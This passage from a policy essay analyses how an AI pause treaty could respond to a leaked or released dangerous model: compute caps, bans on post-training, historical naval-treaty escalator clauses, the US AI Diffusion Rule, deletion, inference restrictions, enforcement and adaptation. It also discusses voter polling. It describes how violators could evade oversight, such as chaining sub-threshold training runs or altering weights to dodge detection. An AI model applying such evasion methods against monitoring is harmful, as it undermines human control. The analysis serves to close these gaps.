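Supporters of a pause also worry about concentrated power. Scher and colleagues list AI-assisted surveillance and oppression among their reasons for wanting a halt, and their agreement would let people keep using existing models. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* rejects proposals to put all advanced AI development in one international organisation, because that organisation would be a single point of failure.

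Scher and colleagues argue mainly from the size of the danger. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They think that even a 10% chance would justify a halt, and that the halt would have to cover every country because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. They doubt that open research could produce defences in time, since some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be much cheaper to carry out than to stop.

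If a cut lowered the risk of extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point, it would save about eight million lives on average, and A's $155 million would be a small price. Defenders of open models can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that the cut would lower the risk at all, particularly if the most dangerous violators hide their chips. They can also point out that a government that controls everyone's computing power is itself a danger, possibly a lasting one.

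### What voters have been asked

American polls show wide support for slowing AI but less agreement about stopping it. In September 2026, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI until a new regulator had set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 25% opposed it and that 63% of Republicans supported it.

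A Politico poll from the same month found only 48% in favour of a pause, 31% against and 22% unsure, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The wording may explain the difference, since the first poll described a pause that would end once rules were in place. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), most preferred measures for safe deployment to either a ban or no regulation.

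Earlier polls asked more general questions. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI development over rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). Gallup found that 80% of American adults would keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed, but did not ask which rules.

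People who support a pause in general may not support taking chips from a company that has obeyed it, and these results don't settle whether they would. The closest evidence is a poll on priorities, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten adults think it very important that the government keep AI under human control, and nearly as many want it to protect workers, while about half think it very important that it promote innovation. Support for a cut might therefore depend on whether people expected it to save or destroy jobs.

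## Other ways to respond to a release

A government that didn't want to take chips from law-abiding companies could leave the cap alone and ban changes to the released model. It could also raise the cap, delete other models, restrict what chips may run, pursue whoever published the weights, or prepare for the harm.

The table compares the options that deal with chips and models, using the earlier example of a company with 16,000 H100s. The company needed two years to build a dangerous model before the release, and needs 73 days after it. For each response, the table shows how long the company would take if it later expelled the inspectors and ignored every rule.

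| Response | Chips the company gives up | Time to finish after an open breach |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the cap to 1,600 | 14,400 | 2 years |
| Ban changes to the released model | None | 73 days |
| Double the cap, and the company buys up to it | None | 37 days |
| Delete the permitted closed models | None | 73 days |
| Restrict what the chips may run | None | 73 days, plus the time to undo the restrictions |

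In the table, only the lower cap restores the two years. But the table is based on the assumptions that the violator still has a lot of training to do and that its chips were declared. If either assumption is wrong, the other responses have advantages.

### Banning changes to the released model

The MIRI agreement's ceiling of 10^23 FLOP on post-training is a rule of this kind. Scher and colleagues had in mind models released before the agreement began, but they define post-training as any training run after a model's pre-training, so the ceiling would also apply to models released later. It wouldn't cover better prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged.

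The technical body could tighten this rule without moving any chips. Its Director-General can lower the FLOP thresholds in an emergency. Article IV also lets the technical body pause a class of monitored training runs if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour. It could try to use this power to pause every run that starts from the released weights. Developers must show inspectors their code and data before any run above 10^22 FLOP, so inspectors could check which model a run started from. Companies could keep running their existing services in the meantime.

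The 10^23 FLOP limit seems to apply to each run separately, which leaves a gap. With 16,000 H100s, a company could complete a run of just under 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, in about ten minutes. If it did a hundred of these runs, each starting from the result of the last, it would add nearly 10^24 FLOP in about 17 hours. A treaty could close this gap by counting all the training that anyone adds to a released model and its derivatives.

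The ban gives inspectors a reason to intervene when they see a forbidden run, but it doesn't slow down a company that ignores them. Whether that matters depends on how fast governments can act. If they could reliably cut the power to a data centre within a week, 73 days might be enough warning, in which case lowering the compute caps would impose a heavy burden for little benefit. If they needed six months to agree on what to do, the company would finish the run before they acted.

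Neither the ban nor a lower cap on large companies would help much if the released model needed only 10^22 FLOP of further training. A cluster of 16 H100s could do that in a week, outside any monitored facility.

### Bigger battleships

Some earlier agreements dealt with breaches by loosening their limits. In March 1936 Britain, France and the United States signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan refused to join. If an outsider built a larger ship, a signatory could exceed the limits as far as its security required under Article 25, one of the treaty's "escalator clauses". It first had to notify the others, and they had up to three months to agree on keeping the increase small. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history site, adds that signatories could in theory declare the whole treaty void if they thought their security required it.

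In early 1938 Japan refused to disclose what it was building, and the United States and Britain invoked the clause. They had no proof that Japan was building an oversized ship, but it had secretly begun the Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937.

*Navy Strength*, a newspaper report from April 1938, described France as unwilling to follow in using the clause unless another European power built ships over 35,000 tons. It also reported a Japanese news agency's view that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the others did.

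On 30 June the three signatories raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Duff Cooper, Britain's navy minister, told Parliament this was higher than Britain had wanted but was "the lowest figure on which agreement could be reached", according to Hansard (1938). Britain promised to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped the other European navies would do the same. Italy accepted the new limit that December, according to UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (1938). The United States ordered 45,000-ton battleships the following year.

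The powers needed a figure they could all accept, so those that wanted the largest ships had the most influence over it. A pause treaty that reopened its chip cap after every release could have the same problem. The talks also took three months, whereas an emergency order under the MIRI agreement lasts only thirty days.

### The American rule that followed open models

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, often called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have loosened its limit without any negotiation. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule in January 2025, tightening export controls on chips and adding a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models.

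A company would have needed a licence to send most countries a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to ML Strategies, officials would have refused applications by default. The rule did not control open weights, on the stated grounds that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones.

The rule also did not control closed models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that this let the threshold "float upwards" as developers published stronger models. For example, a company with a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could have exported it without a licence once someone else published a model trained with 3 × 10^26. If stolen weights counted as published, a thief could also have raised the threshold by releasing them.

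Thompson Hine (2025), another law firm, describes the exempt closed models as those "less powerful" than the best open one. ArentFox Schiff's version compares training operations, so it could exempt different models. If a leaked model was very capable because its developer had distilled it or trained it efficiently, its publication would barely raise the threshold in operations.

The rule's limit on further training was looser than the MIRI agreement's. Under the guidelines for approved foreign data centres in BIS (2025), an operator could fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25% of the operations used to train it. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is 250 times MIRI's limit on post-training. The guidelines also exempted intentional publication, so an operator that could not transfer weights to a particular foreign facility could still publish them.

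Companies never had to comply with the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace it, according to Pillsbury. In February 2026, BIS submitted a final rule for White House review that was supposed to rescind parts of the framework, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

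### Why some limits loosen

The naval treaty and the export rule both concerned a country's position relative to its rivals. Britain accepted smaller battleships on the understanding that other navies would too. Once Japan built larger ones, the old limit left British ships at a disadvantage. Export controls work by denying rivals something they can't get elsewhere, so withholding a closed model from a country that can download a better one achieves little.

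The breakout proposal addresses a danger that exists regardless of who is ahead. If the cap doubled after a release and companies bought chips up to the new limit, violators would have less work left to do and more hardware available.

Governments that saw advanced AI mainly as a weapon would probably still want to raise the cap, especially if the model came from a country outside the pause that had plenty of chips. They would fear falling behind that country more than they feared their own companies. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore depend on both governments continuing to believe that superintelligence threatened them whoever built it. Current American policy on open models is fairly permissive. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reports that the government's voluntary review framework apparently leaves out open models, which may mean the government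 wants more American ones.

It might be reasonable for governments to loosen some restrictions after a release. If thorough tests found that the released model was still far from dangerous, governments might have set the permitted capability threshold too low, and they could raise it without changing the compute cap. A ban on using a model that anyone can download also mostly restrains people who obey the law. *AI breakout time* partly accepts the case for loosening, since it treats the capability threshold as having already risen.

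The naval powers also loosened the limit on battleship size while keeping another limit in place. When a member of Parliament asked Cooper whether the larger battleships would affect the agreement on the relative sizes of the British and German fleets, he said the proportions would stay exactly the same.

### Deleting the strongest closed models

*AI breakout time* proposes destroying the weights of leading closed models at the start of a pause. Destroying them after a release that triggers a lower cap achieves little, because the released model exceeds the permitted threshold and is therefore already stronger than the closed models the pause allows.

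Capabilities don't all rise together, as Kimi K3's weakness at cyberattacks showed. A released model might be exceptionally good at AI research but worse at biology than a permitted closed model. A violator who could steal the closed model, or train on its outputs, might combine the two models' strengths. Deleting the closed model would prevent this, but its users would lose a service that was within the rules.

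Deleting what the publisher did not release is easier to justify. The developer might still have a stronger unreleased version of the model, the training data, or records of which experiments worked. These could save a violator months, so the authority would have good reason to seize or destroy them before they leaked too.

Verifying the deletion would be difficult. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels. Other countries could see whether a battleship had been scrapped, but a model with 1,000 gigabytes of weights fits on an ordinary hard drive, so a company could delete it from every data centre while one employee kept a copy.

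Better security would cost less than deletion and still make a second leak less likely. The BIS guidelines required approved data centres to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If a connection was fast enough for somebody to extract the weights within six months, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, closely reviewed interface. For a 1,000-gigabyte model, that threshold is only about 63 kilobytes a second.

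### Restricting what chips may run

If a model could do serious harm without further training, restrictions on training would come too late. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments would then have to control inference too. They think governments would also have to do this for AI that could automate much of AI research, because it might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for limits on hardware.

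For a large company that obeys the rules, a limit on inference could achieve more than a lower cap. Even after a tenfold cut, the company with 100,000 H100s in the earlier example could run 175,000 sessions of the released model. If inspectors allowed monitored chips to run only approved models, the company could keep all its hardware for ordinary services but could not run the released model.

Inspectors would need a list of permitted models, because a list of forbidden ones would be too easy to evade. If inspectors looked only for exact copies of the released model, an operator could evade detection by changing a few numbers in the file of weights. With a list of permitted models, inspectors could use a computer to check that a file exactly matches an approved copy.

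Even an approved list would not show what people were using the permitted models for. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Companies already watch for customers who try to make biological weapons, but it is unclear whether they catch them all or whether their monitoring would still work with more capable models. Closer monitoring would also expose more of what ordinary customers write.

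Inspectors could instead change the hardware so that it runs models well but trains them poorly. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running one does. Article VII would let the technical body limit the connections between chips, for instance by requiring slower network cables. The body could also restrict the chips' speed, memory bandwidth or numerical precision.

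A company that broke the rules would have to replace the cables before it could train efficiently, which would add some time to the 73 days. The owner could keep using its chips, so slower cables might be a good first step while testers assessed the release. Slower cables would become less effective if researchers found ways to train with less communication, which is one reason the MIRI agreement would restrict research into distributed training.

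These rules apply only to monitored chips. Someone with 16 H100s at home could still run about 280 sessions, and a lower cap on large companies wouldn't affect them either.

### Pursuing whoever published the model

Governments could order websites to remove the weights. That can't recall existing copies, but it might limit how many more are made. Over a home connection of 100 megabits a second, a 1,000-gigabyte model takes about 22 hours to download, so a removal on the first day would interrupt many home downloads. Over a 10-gigabit connection it takes about 13 minutes, and the organisations with enough chips to build something dangerous are the most likely to have fast connections.

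Catching the publisher would matter more if they had more models to release. Suppose a criminal group had stolen three models and planned to release one each month, and each release halved the remaining work. The authority would have to halve the cap three times, leaving companies with an eighth of their chips. An arrest after the first release could prevent the other two cuts, though it would not restore the breakout time lost to the first release.

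A government might also claim authority over foreign developers. The AI Diffusion Rule covered controlled weights that companies produced abroad with chips subject to American export law, including models they had modified through post-training. This would have given American officials a legal basis to act against a developer that never operated in the United States. However, the rule excluded published weights, so the control no longer applied once a model was public. A pause treaty would need to make unauthorised publication itself an offence.

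The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues allows force only after consultation and sanctions have failed. Article XII covers these Protective Actions. Article V would make them easier by moving chips into declared facilities, where other countries could more easily destroy the chips if a member kept breaking the agreement. Scher and colleagues hope that the threat of losing the chips would deter violations. They considered requiring data centres to be located away from cities but decided against it, partly because they think governments could probably shut down most data centres without much collateral damage.

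Attacking the publisher's data centre would not undo the release, and many publishers would not have a data centre. Force makes more sense against an organisation that has started to build something dangerous from the released model. In that case it could achieve more than a lower cap, because the violator could lose all its chips rather than the nine-tenths it would lose under the cap.

A strike also works better after the cap is cut. Suppose other governments take 60 days to agree on one. By then, a company with 16,000 chips would have less than two weeks of work left, while a company with 1,600 would have done only about 8% of it. A violator that had stored a partly trained model elsewhere could resume on any other chips it found, but it would have less to resume with if the strike came early in training.

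The United States and China have the most AI chips, and an attack on either country's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. Force can also make later verification harder, as it did in Iran after the attacks of June 2025.

### Preparing for the harm

All these responses try to limit who can do what with AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2025), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues argue that governments should also reduce the harm a capability causes once people have it. They expect the development and spread of a given capability to become harder to control as more developers become able to produce it.

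Bernardi and colleagues divide the measures according to when they take effect. Some make harmful use less likely, some stop attempted misuse from doing damage, and others limit the consequences after damage has occurred. Against a biological attack, for example, companies that make DNA to order could refuse to supply dangerous sequences, better ventilation and masks could stop people from being infected, and hospitals could keep treatments in reserve. These measures would work even if the attacker had the released model on a laptop, out of reach of any cap.

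Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. She argued in 2025 that governments should use this period to prepare. Based on the lags that Epoch AI and UK AISI measured in 2026, it would last roughly four to seven months. During that time, companies could use a closed model to search their software for flaws before attackers had an open model of similar ability.

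A release in breach of a pause could remove the buffer, because if no permitted model was as capable as the released one, defenders and attackers would get that capability on the same day. Governments could partly restore the buffer by letting a small, closely guarded group study more capable models during the pause, but those models might leak. Without such a group, defenders would have to prepare for capabilities they could not yet test.

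Scher and colleagues support better defences but don't think they are enough, because they expect some attacks to remain much cheaper than any defence. Even where defence has the advantage in the long run, attackers may have it at first. For instance, it might eventually be possible to secure all critical computer systems, but AI could probably attack them before that work was finished. A superintelligence might also invent weapons or methods of psychological manipulation that nobody had prepared for.

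This last point is strongest against relying on adaptation to cope with superintelligence. It is weaker for a released model whose main danger is finding known kinds of software flaws, which developers already know how to fix. The disagreement then depends on how quickly developers could fix the flaws and how many people would install the updates.

One argument against lowering the cap is that defenders might also need more compute after a release. As a rough guide, UK AISI estimates that one full-length attempt by GLM-5.2 to attack a simulated network costs about $46. At that price, a security company would spend $4.6 million to test 10,000 real networks ten times each. If all of that money went to renting chips at $2 an hour each, the work would take about six days on 16,000 chips or 60 days on 1,600. A cut from 16,000 chips to 1,600 would slow this company as much as it slowed a violator,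 while attackers could start with a single network.

However, ten companies with 1,600 chips each could divide the networks between them and finish the tests in six days, provided that the rules did not treat their cooperation as pooling. Once the flaws were known, more chips would not help hospitals or water companies install the fixes. The need for extra compute is therefore a stronger objection to cutting the total number of chips than to lowering the cap per entity.

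If an organisation needed a large cluster for defensive work, the authority could let it keep its surplus chips for a fixed period, with inspectors on site and slow connections between the chips. The owner could still take back full control of the chips by openly breaking the rules, so each exemption would reduce the breakout time that the cut was meant to restore.
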